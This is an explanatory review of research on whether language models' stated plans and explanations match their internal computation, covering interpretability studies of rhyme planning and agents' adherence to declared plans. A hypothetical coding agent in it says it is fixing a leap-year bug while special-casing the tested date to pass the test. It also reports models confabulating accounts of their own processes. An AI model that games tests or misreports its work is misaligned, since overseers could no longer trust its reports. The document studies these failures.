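# Do language models' explanations of their plans match their internal computation?

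## What does it mean for a model's account of its plan to be faithful?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies now run these models as agents, using a surrounding program that lets the model read files, run code and look at the results, repeating these steps until it finishes a task. People who rely on an agent often want to know what it is trying to achieve and how, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. The model's answer is usually fluent and sensible. An *account* is any text in which a model states its goal, its plan or the reasons for what it did. Researchers call an account *faithful* when it correctly describes what caused the behaviour. Whether models give faithful accounts is an open question with practical importance.

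### How a language model computes

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, has two main parts. Attention mixes into each token's list some information from other tokens, weighted by relevance, and a small network then reworks each list on its own. The numbers that the model computes at each layer are its *activations*. After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities for what comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

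P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

To produce text, the software samples a token from the distribution (draws one at random), adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the software nearly always draws the most likely token, and at a high one it draws unlikely tokens more often.

In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at a position stay the same as the text grows. When a model explains a choice it made 200 tokens ago, it can still draw on the activations that produced that choice, as long as the agent's software has kept the earlier text instead of replacing it with a summary. The explanation can therefore depend on what caused the choice, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that it will.

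Training sets the model's parameters, the fixed numbers that determine this arithmetic. In pretraining, developers adjust them so that the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next, using text that can run to trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as instructions with good responses or worked solutions to problems. Reinforcement learning instead has the model produce its own outputs, scores them, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks the result, giving +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one.

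No stage of standard training compares what a model writes about itself with its activations. In pretraining, the model learns what explanations sound like from text in which people explain themselves. Preference training then favours the explanations that raters like, and training that rewards working code doesn't score the explanation.

### Goals, plans and three kinds of text

A *goal* is the outcome that a system's choices serve, and a *plan* is the series of steps it takes to get there. When a traveller's train is cancelled and they take the bus instead, their plan changes but their goal doesn't. Saying that a language model has a goal in this sense means that its choices adapt to circumstances in ways that keep producing the same outcome, whether or not the model wants anything. A model's account can be right about its plan but wrong about its goal, as when an agent correctly lists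 the files it will edit but misdescribes what the edits are for.

A model may plan without writing the plan down. A *latent plan* is an internal representation of a later output that causes that output and shapes what comes before it. Users can read three kinds of account: a *declared plan*, which the model writes before it acts; a *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning text it writes before a final answer; and an explanation it gives after it has answered or acted.

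An explanation can help cause an answer only if the model writes it first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, formalizes the two cases. A model that explains afterwards draws its answer y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then draws the explanation z from p(z | x, y). A model that uses a chain of thought r draws r from p(r | x) and then the answer from p(y | x, r). An explanation written afterwards can at most record what caused the answer. A chain of thought may itself be a cause because it is part of the input to everything that follows, although the answer may depend very little on it. Researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to get better answers, as Sun notes, and their use as explanations is a by-product. A declared plan can also become inaccurate after the model writes it, because many actions follow and new information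 arrives between them.

### Faithful and plausible

The vocabulary for this question comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. Suppose developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier. The generator's explanations will read well because it was trained to imitate human ones, but they may have nothing to do with how the classifier decides.

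Jacovi and Goldberg also imagined a tool that claims to highlight the words that mattered to a model's answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool, because the odd highlights would make them distrust the wrong answers. Every highlight would still be a false statement about the model, so even an explanation that demonstrably helps people need not be faithful.

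Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping human judgements of quality out of any test of faithfulness. A person who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A convincing account is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful accounts are convincing more often than unfaithful ones, and training pushes models to sound convincing whether or not their accounts are faithful. Accounts that make sense to people might be more likely to be right if models trained on human text reason somewhat as people do, but whether they do is in doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false explanation of it, and who would be better off with no explanation.

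Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is far shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and on some inputs it will diverge from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Someone deciding whether to let an agent into a live database needs the explanation to state the agent's goal and next steps correctly, but doesn't need it to describe the arithmetic behind them.

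### People's reports of their own reasons

Psychologists have studied this problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) compared the reasons people gave for their behaviour with influences that researchers had arranged. In one experiment, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. In another, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate of target answers like "Tide", from 10% to 20%, but the students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

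Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons often rely on a theory of what usually causes what instead of introspecting. Their best evidence is that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same predictions as the participants' reports, including the mistakes. If so, a report can be correct just because the real cause is obvious. An older experiment by Norman Maier also supports this. Participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once, and many solved the problem soon after Maier casually set one cord swinging. Slightly under a third of them credited the hint. But when Maier first showed some participants a useless hint, all of them credited that one instead, which casts doubt on whether even the correct reports came from introspection.

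The strong reading, that people have no access to their own reasons, has not held up. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that the process is the proper object of introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from experiments in which people made 100 choices between homes or between films and then stated how much weight they had put on each of nine attributes. The stated weights correlated with the weights inferred from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films.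 Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy did clearly worse.

The participants were making deliberate comparisons and knew from the start to watch how they chose, so the result does not overturn the stockings finding. People seem to have access to some of their reasons and to guess at others. They may not be able to tell which they are doing, since people's questionnaire ratings of their own introspectiveness did not predict their accuracy in the same studies.

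Language models can make a similar mistake, with fewer safeguards against it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description had six steps, and in the last one the model wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Writers say such things about their work, and the training data contains many of their accounts. A confident, made-up account given with no intent to deceive is called a *confabulation*.

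### Three ways for an account to be true

Consider a coding agent. A function wrongly rejects 29 February in leap years, and a test that tries 29 February 2028 fails. The agent writes that it will repair the bug. Suppose that what drives its choices is getting the test to pass, a goal that reinforcement learning on passing tests could easily produce. The account is then plausible and unfaithful, and it may go unnoticed for a long time, because correcting the leap-year rule is one way to pass the test. An agent bent on repair and an agent bent on passing would often make the same edit. They part company when the proper repair is hard and a line accepting that single date is easy. (One working assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind tests of faithfulness is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. For goals, at least on any limited set of tasks,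 that looks wrong.)

Now suppose the agent gives a true account. The state it describes may have caused the report: the activations that steer its edits towards a passing test also lead it to write that it is trying to get the test to pass. Comșa and Shanahan define introspection in a model by this kind of causal link. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets stricter conditions: the report must be accurate, it must change if the state changes, the state's influence on it must not run through text the model has already written, and the model must register the state as its own before putting it into words. The second condition matters most here. If the agent's goal really became repair, its report should change too, and if the report would be the same under either goal, it was accurate only by luck. Researchers can test for this by planting a state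 in the model and checking whether the report changes to match, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does. They can also check whether deciding and reporting share the same internal computation, which is the criterion in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026).

The agent may instead infer its reasons as an outsider would. It rereads its code, finds a line that accepts 29 February 2028 and no other leap day, and concludes that it was trying to pass a test. This explanation is true and useful to a busy user, but a second model with the same transcript could have written it. It also comes after the agent has acted. Inference fails when the record is ambiguous. If the agent had corrected the leap-year rule, the code would not show which goal it was pursuing.

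Researchers disagree about whether such inference counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, the model described its recent responses as consistent and not very creative, and estimated "relatively low". They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the answer through the text. Lindsey's conditions exclude it for the same reason. The correct answer is also weak evidence, since the model answered the same question inaccurately at a high setting. Lindsey's stricter usage is more helpful to readers who want an account to tell them something that isn't already in the transcript. That would require privileged access. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) defines a model as having privileged access if it explains itself better than another model can with equal resources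 and the same view of the first model's inputs and outputs.

An account can also become true because the later steps follow it. The agent writes that it will correct the leap-year rule and will not add an exception for the tested date. That sentence becomes part of the input to every later step, and if the edits follow it, the text itself is the plan. This takes no self-knowledge, since a user could have typed the sentence with the same effect. It can be tested by altering the sentence and seeing whether the edits change with it. Li wants training to make explanations and behaviour each track the other. In Li's example, developers train a medical model to state that it ignores users' suggested diagnoses, and its diagnoses should then become less swayed by them. Li presents this as a goal and grants that it may be impossible to enforce for every kind of change.

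In this last case, the agent's account may be faithful about its plan but not about its goal, because the written plan can govern the agent's steps without changing the goal. For example, the agent may correct the leap-year rule as promised, then add the exception anyway when the test still fails for an unrelated reason. Its account was faithful about the plan only until it added the exception.

### Reading and changing activations

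Researchers often cannot tell from a transcript alone whether an internal state caused the model's report or the model made a good guess. They therefore also work directly with the model's activations, mostly using four tools.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether the coding agent is about to write an exception for the tested date. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

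*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run with those from another to see whether the output changes. Researchers might run the agent once with the test visible and once without it, then copy the activations at one layer from the second run into the first. If the agent now repairs the function where it previously added an exception, those activations affect its choice.

*Steering* adds a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations to change what the model does. If adding a direction shifts the agent's edits from repair to exceptions but its account stays the same, the account does not depend on whatever the direction changed.

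A single number in an activation usually helps represent many unrelated things. To separate these, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called *sparse features*, from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions match a recognisable concept, but people or other models have to name the concepts, and a name can be plausible but wrong, like any other explanation.

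## Does a model form plans that it does not write down?

Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for an unwritten plan, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier line and the words before it have to lead there sensibly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it. The researchers expected improvisation.

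The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the small networks in the model's layers using 30 million sparse features. They could then trace which features had contributed to "rabbit". An important group was active on the newline token after "grab it,", before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

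A transcoder only approximates the model, so a trace of this kind is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features in the model itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as its ending. A second trace, starting from the word "like", helps explain why the middle changed. The "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, and a comparison is a natural way to get from hunger to a rabbit. Steering at any other token had no effect on the final word. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. One verse about a bot named Claude then continued "who tried to be helpful and green", and across the sample the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

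They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Their tracing method also gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The couplet therefore shows that a model can plan a line, but not how often models do. (Anthropic has since seen the same planned "rabbit" in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, by translating its activations into text, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes.)

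### Why predicting a later word is not enough

Researchers previously looked for planning by training probes to predict a model's later output from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a successful probe does not show that the model has a plan. For example, if a model is printing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no planning.

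They instead propose two causal conditions. Suppose the input has n tokens and the model internally represents some token or concept t.

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k > 1.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write a context that makes t fit.

Haiku's "rabbit" features meet both conditions, because they led the model to write both "rabbit" and the comparison before it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. But the model can predict "is" without representing the capital, so the "Austin" representation probably doesn't contribute to "is". If so, there is no backward planning,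 and therefore no latent plan under this definition.

Some of the information that probes extract from activations is also available in the text. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and labelled each event by whether it changed a character, a relationship or the wider story world. Probes predicted the type of an event at least four events ahead better than guesses based on how often each type occurred overall. But they clearly beat predictors that used the preceding text alone only for the next event. Steering the model OLMo along a probe's direction changed the share of social events in its stories. Steering Gemma gave no comparable control, although probes predicted its next events about as well as OLMo's.

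How far ahead a probe can read also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models producing text from a formal grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models searching for a path through a graph held much more information about distant tokens. This difference makes sense if a path's destination constrains its early steps, but it doesn't show whether the models used the information to choose those steps.

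A failed probe is also weak evidence. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) distinguishes the claims that activations contain information about a possible future, that the model is working out that future, and that the result affects its choice. Sion trained a probe to identify the path that a model had not taken through a small symbolic world. It scored 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice. Sion concludes only that this probe failed, which leaves open whether the model represented alternatives. A successful result could also have been misleading, because a probe that detects the chosen path can sometimes identify the other one by elimination.

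### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen applied their conditions to five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The article comes before the noun, so a model can reliably choose "an" only if something about "accountant" already influences the choice.

The measure was recall, the share of cases needing a given article in which the model predicted it. All five models had recall above 0.8 for "a", but this was easy because "a" is more common. The two smallest models, at 0.6B and 1.7B, predicted "a" every time, so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 only at 14B. In a similar task, which began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", models below 14B could calculate the answer but still produced phrases like "there are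 1 dog". The smaller models therefore did not fail only because they couldn't work out what came next.

Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active at the word "is", just before the article. When they set such features to zero in cases the model had got right, it became worse at choosing "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases it had got wrong, it became much better, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither change made much difference where the right article was "a", probably because the model writes "a" by default. The 4B and 8B models also had far fewer planning features active when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded, so they seem to have the mechanism but not use it reliably.

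The direction for "accountant" might instead happen to resemble the direction that raises the probability of "an", with no intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that choosing "an" is just starting to write it. This is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models showed the same pattern. It would be natural to call this a very short plan.

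### Planning a whole line

The Qwen-3 models showed less planning when writing couplets, which is a harder task. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track the approaching line break became active. Attention then carried the rhyming sound forward from the end of the first line, and the model produced a word to match.

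To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a sound from another couplet. With this steering, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so those features affect the ending. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, then had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. Steering had changed the middle of the line, but those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

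In a small minority of couplets, however, the larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Adding such features while a model continued a children's story sometimes led it to write a whole phrase that suited the word. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning increases with model size, but that even the 14B model seldom plans several tokens ahead.

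Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, make a stronger claim for planning, calling it a universal mechanism after testing 23 models with 1B to 32B parameters. They steered the models using the difference between average activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme and those with another. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The researchers then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what remained. Even with no line to rhyme with, it produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have pointed towards that ending. In question answering, steering towards a different noun also shifted the choice of article before it in all 23 models.

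The two groups disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while they compared the lines, which could have hidden a modest contribution from the words. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the words, but they required only a result above chance, and the words of a line can make a rhyme slightly more likely even if the model hasn't chosen the last word. Like Hanna and Ameisen, they found weaker signs in smaller models. "Universal" seems too strong for the kind of planning Haiku showed with "rabbit", though it seems right if it means only that the coming rhyme has some influence on the words before it.

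### Where the rhyme information sits

If a model has planned its rhyme by the newline, changing its activations there should change the rhyme. If it instead looks back at the first line when it needs a rhyme, only changes at the earlier rhyming word should matter. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions in three families of open models. Probes found information about the coming rhyme at the newline, and more of it in larger models, but activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other at all layers. The table shows the share of completed lines that switched to the other rhyme for four of the 14 models.

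| Model | Patching the rhyming word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B clearly depended on the newline. Patching one layer at a time showed that the rhyming word controls the outcome in the early layers, but around layer 30 its influence drops sharply and the newline's rises. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between positions. Patching only the route through those heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced the newline's entire activation at the best single layer.

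The other models contained the information at the newline, but it had almost no effect there, so probing can find information that has little causal role at that position. The Gemma result covers only forward planning, because Ma and Rui measured how lines ended, not whether the earlier words prepared for the ending. It also rests on five pairs of prompts. But Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone can't explain this, since the effect was pronounced in a 9B Gemma model but not in the 70B Llama model.

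An attempted replication shows how easily an effect on the next word can be mistaken for a plan. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported reproducing Haiku's planning site, the newline, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a July 2026 correction, the effective position was the last token before the rhyming word, not the newline. Intervening on that last token may only force the next word, without changing any plan.

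Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, then steered small models at the newline and let them write the whole line. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. Excluding lines that ended by repeating that word, steering did not reliably change how often the line ended on the injected rhyme. Jacopin also replaced the newline's activations at every layer with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyming word. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

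Jacopin reasonably describes the newline plan as "not recovered" in these models. They have at most 2.6B parameters and may be too small to plan a line. A plan could also take a form that the available features don't capture, though the patching test, which doesn't use features, found no sign of one either. The simplest possibility is that these models choose the rhyme when they reach it. These findings don't refute the result for Haiku, a much larger model whose internals outside researchers cannot test in the same way.

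### Planning and improvising in code

The same model may plan in one place and improvise in another. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out a definition that researchers can apply to any text. Suppose a model is about to write one token, and a later token in its output is the suspected target. A feature counts as a plan if it meets two criteria:

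- *Future-token encoding*: the feature's direction promotes the target, placing it among the tokens whose scores it raises most.
- *Precursor influence*: subtracting the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between there and the target, and removes the target from the output.

Gemma 2 2B followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, where cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab") combined. The model appears to have improvised the rhyme.

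The researchers also examined 60 short Python tasks that the model had solved. They classified 13 as planned, 11 as improvised, and the other 36 as neither. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second value. Just before the model wrote a comma in the sorting command, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would later select the second value (Python counts from zero). When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never specified what to sort by.

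An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still formed plans, though sometimes bad ones. In a task that required a mathematical formula, its features promoted two competing continuations, and suppressing the wrong one led the model to write the correct formula. Instruction training may therefore improve a model's choice among plans more than its ability to form them.

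These counts are a poor guide to how often models plan. The researchers withheld a label when the target already appeared in the prompt or when steering produced nonsense, so some unclassified tasks may involve real plans. The definition can also count cases that are not plans. Once the model has closed the bracket, it can no longer write the later "1" inside it, so the "1" would disappear whether or not the comma had been a step towards it. Hanna and Ameisen would want evidence that the words in between prepare for the target, not just that they change.

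### What an account can be right or wrong about

Suppose a model explains its couplet by writing, "I wanted to end on the rhyming word, so I built the line around it." This would be true of Haiku's "rabbit" line, because Haiku represented the word before it began the line, and that representation shaped both the comparison and the ending. The same explanation would be false, on the available evidence, for Gemma 2 2B's "crunchy habit" line. A reader could not tell which explanation to believe from the couplets alone.

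The Qwen-3 models are an intermediate case. An accurate explanation of one of their couplets might be that the line had to match a certain sound and that the model chose the rhyming word near the end. An explanation that the model had chosen the word from the start would place the choice too early, even though the constraint was real.

The same mistake can occur with code. A model that rereads its finished program can infer a plan that matches every step, just as an outside reader could. But if the model chose each step only when it reached it, it never had that plan. Even if the model did have an unwritten plan, its report may not be based on it. For instance, Haiku's explanation of how it adds two numbers does not match the method that Lindsey and colleagues traced.

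These experiments found plans for particular words or fragments of code, usually no more than a line or so ahead. An agent's account of its plans covers larger decisions, such as which file to edit next and why. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing causes back from whole actions, such as a refusal or a suggestion, but note that little work has done so. They also give a reason to expect more planning in agents than in the models they tested. In pretraining, the text always supplies the correct previous token, so a model that fails to plan for "accountant" is still given the "an" before it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so training should reward looking ahead.

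## Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

A declared plan can become true because the agent follows it, unlike an explanation given afterwards. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Verify Before You Commit* that an agent reuses its reasoning and may save it to memory, including any mistakes.

Text that comes before an action can strongly affect which action a model chooses. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test on 400 pairs of actions in ALFWorld, a household simulation in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. Researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for one action in each pair, and the model chose that action 81.75% of the time (further training lowered this to 28.25%). But the test covered only single choices, so it doesn't show whether a plan keeps influencing actions over many steps.

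In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, 11.5% of reports described an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan it had already given the user. The study collected reports of failures, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents abandon their plans.

### How often agents keep to a declared plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on four benchmarks: 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks in Mind2Web, 204 more in WebArena, and 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified.

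The model first chose one of four kinds of plan. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps, a *sequential* plan allows changes after each result, a *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals, and a *search* plan sets out alternative routes. The model then wrote its plan, and the software added it to the context of an ordinary agent loop. In this loop, the model picked one action at a time and was not forced to follow the plan.

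A rule-based program compared the plan with the actions. It discarded text that didn't describe an action and tried to match each remaining step to something the agent had done. A run counted as following its plan only if every step the program could check had a match, in the declared order. Extra actions were allowed, so if the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine, the agent could look at two countertops first and still pass.

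The table shows the percentage of runs that kept the declared structure, averaged over three repeats.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
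| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
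| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench is well below that. Some of the zeros for long plans come from very few runs.

Longer plans fare worse partly because a plan counts as completed only if the agent carries out every step. An agent with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 33% of five-step plans but only 11% of ten-step plans. Gemma's fall on ALFWorld, from 49.6% to 4.8%, is much too steep for this to explain fully. A limit of 24 actions per run may also have cut some long plans short.

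In Oota and colleagues' table, agents followed WebArena plans, which averaged 5.1 to 6.7 steps, more often than plans of the same length on other benchmarks. The table therefore doesn't support their view that agents did better on WebArena because its plans were short. The matching rules differ between benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap.

Two people also judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. This gives the program some support, but the low agreement also suggests that people have no shared idea of what keeping to a plan means. The percentages are rough, though outside WebArena it seems safe to say that these agents usually failed to carry out a plan of six or more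 steps in full and in order.

### When software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built a control program for each kind of plan. The hierarchical program, for instance, hands each subgoal to a worker. These programs guarantee the plan's structure, but the agent can still run out of actions before finishing.

Task success rose, in some cases a lot. DeepSeek's success rate went from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld under the search program, and from 36.0% to 44.2% on SWE-bench under the hierarchical one. These gains come from the best of the four programs for each benchmark, applied to every task regardless of the plan the model had declared. When the program matched the model's own choice of plan, success was 72.1% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on SWE-bench. On WebArena, success fell slightly, from 47.2% to 46.0%, when DeepSeek's choice was enforced.

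The search program usually tries three or four plans and has a judge model pick the best attempt, so some of its gain could come from extra chances rather than from following the plan. Three ordinary runs with the same judge reached only 52.6% on ALFWorld with DeepSeek, so extra chances explain little of the gain there. The predefined program is a cleaner test of the effect of following a plan, since it holds the agent to a fixed list. On ALFWorld it raised success from 48.0% to 55.6% for DeepSeek, from 54.0% to 55.0% for Qwen, and from 15.3% to 51.5% for Gemma. Following the plan seems, by itself, to help a weak agent far more than a better one.

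An agent can also succeed without finishing its plan. DeepSeek did best on SWE-bench with the hierarchical program, but it finished only 16% of the planned units in the one set of runs with completion data. Enforcing a plan makes it a better guide to how the agent will organise its work, but not to how much of that work the agent will do.

### From reasoning to decision to action

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) examined single decisions in simulated Texas Hold'em poker. Wang asked separately whether an agent's decision followed from its reasoning and whether the agent then did what it had decided.

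Agents almost always acted on the decisions they declared. They had to write the decision on a labelled line and then give the action. The two disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, though only 62% of DeepSeek's responses contained a usable label.

Wang also tried extracting the decision from the agents' free text, and the apparent inconsistency rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. DeepSeek's answers contained almost no free text to search. The search program took the last phrase that looked like a decision, so it often picked an option that the agent had mentioned but rejected. Most of the apparent unfaithfulness therefore came from parsing errors.

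The problem also appears outside poker. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three automated methods to judge whether chains of thought acknowledged a planted hint in 10,276 cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The methods rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the same cases as faithful. One method checked only whether the text mentioned the hint, while the strictest checked whether the text treated the hint as a reason. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under one method and seventh under another. Differences between studies' faithfulness rates may therefore be due more to the scoring than to the models.

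The low poker figures are also limited evidence, because the label comes just before the action and the model has to do little more than repeat a word. The gap between judging and acting is larger on other tasks. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that always required an external tool. One version of Qwen3-235B correctly judged that it needed the tool but failed to use it more often than the reverse, by 42.58 percentage points. In the version trained to reason first, the difference was only 1.96 points.

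Wang found more mismatches between the reasoning and the decision. Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify calling (matching the current bet), the rule it was using, and its decision. In one hand, it estimated 42% and needed 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if the estimate was more than five points above the requirement, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

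Rule violations made up a third of the errors that Wang could analyse; the rest came from bad estimates or close calls. Of the 218 decisions that broke the stated rule, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule required. This suggests that caution was a cause, because arithmetic slips would have gone both ways. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such violations from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, which also points to caution. Rule violations made up a smaller share of DeepSeek's errors, at 8.4%.

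Haiku's stated decision predicted its action very well, but its stated rule predicted the decision less well. The aside about marginal strength was probably closer to the real reason for the decision.

### Does the plan keep its influence?

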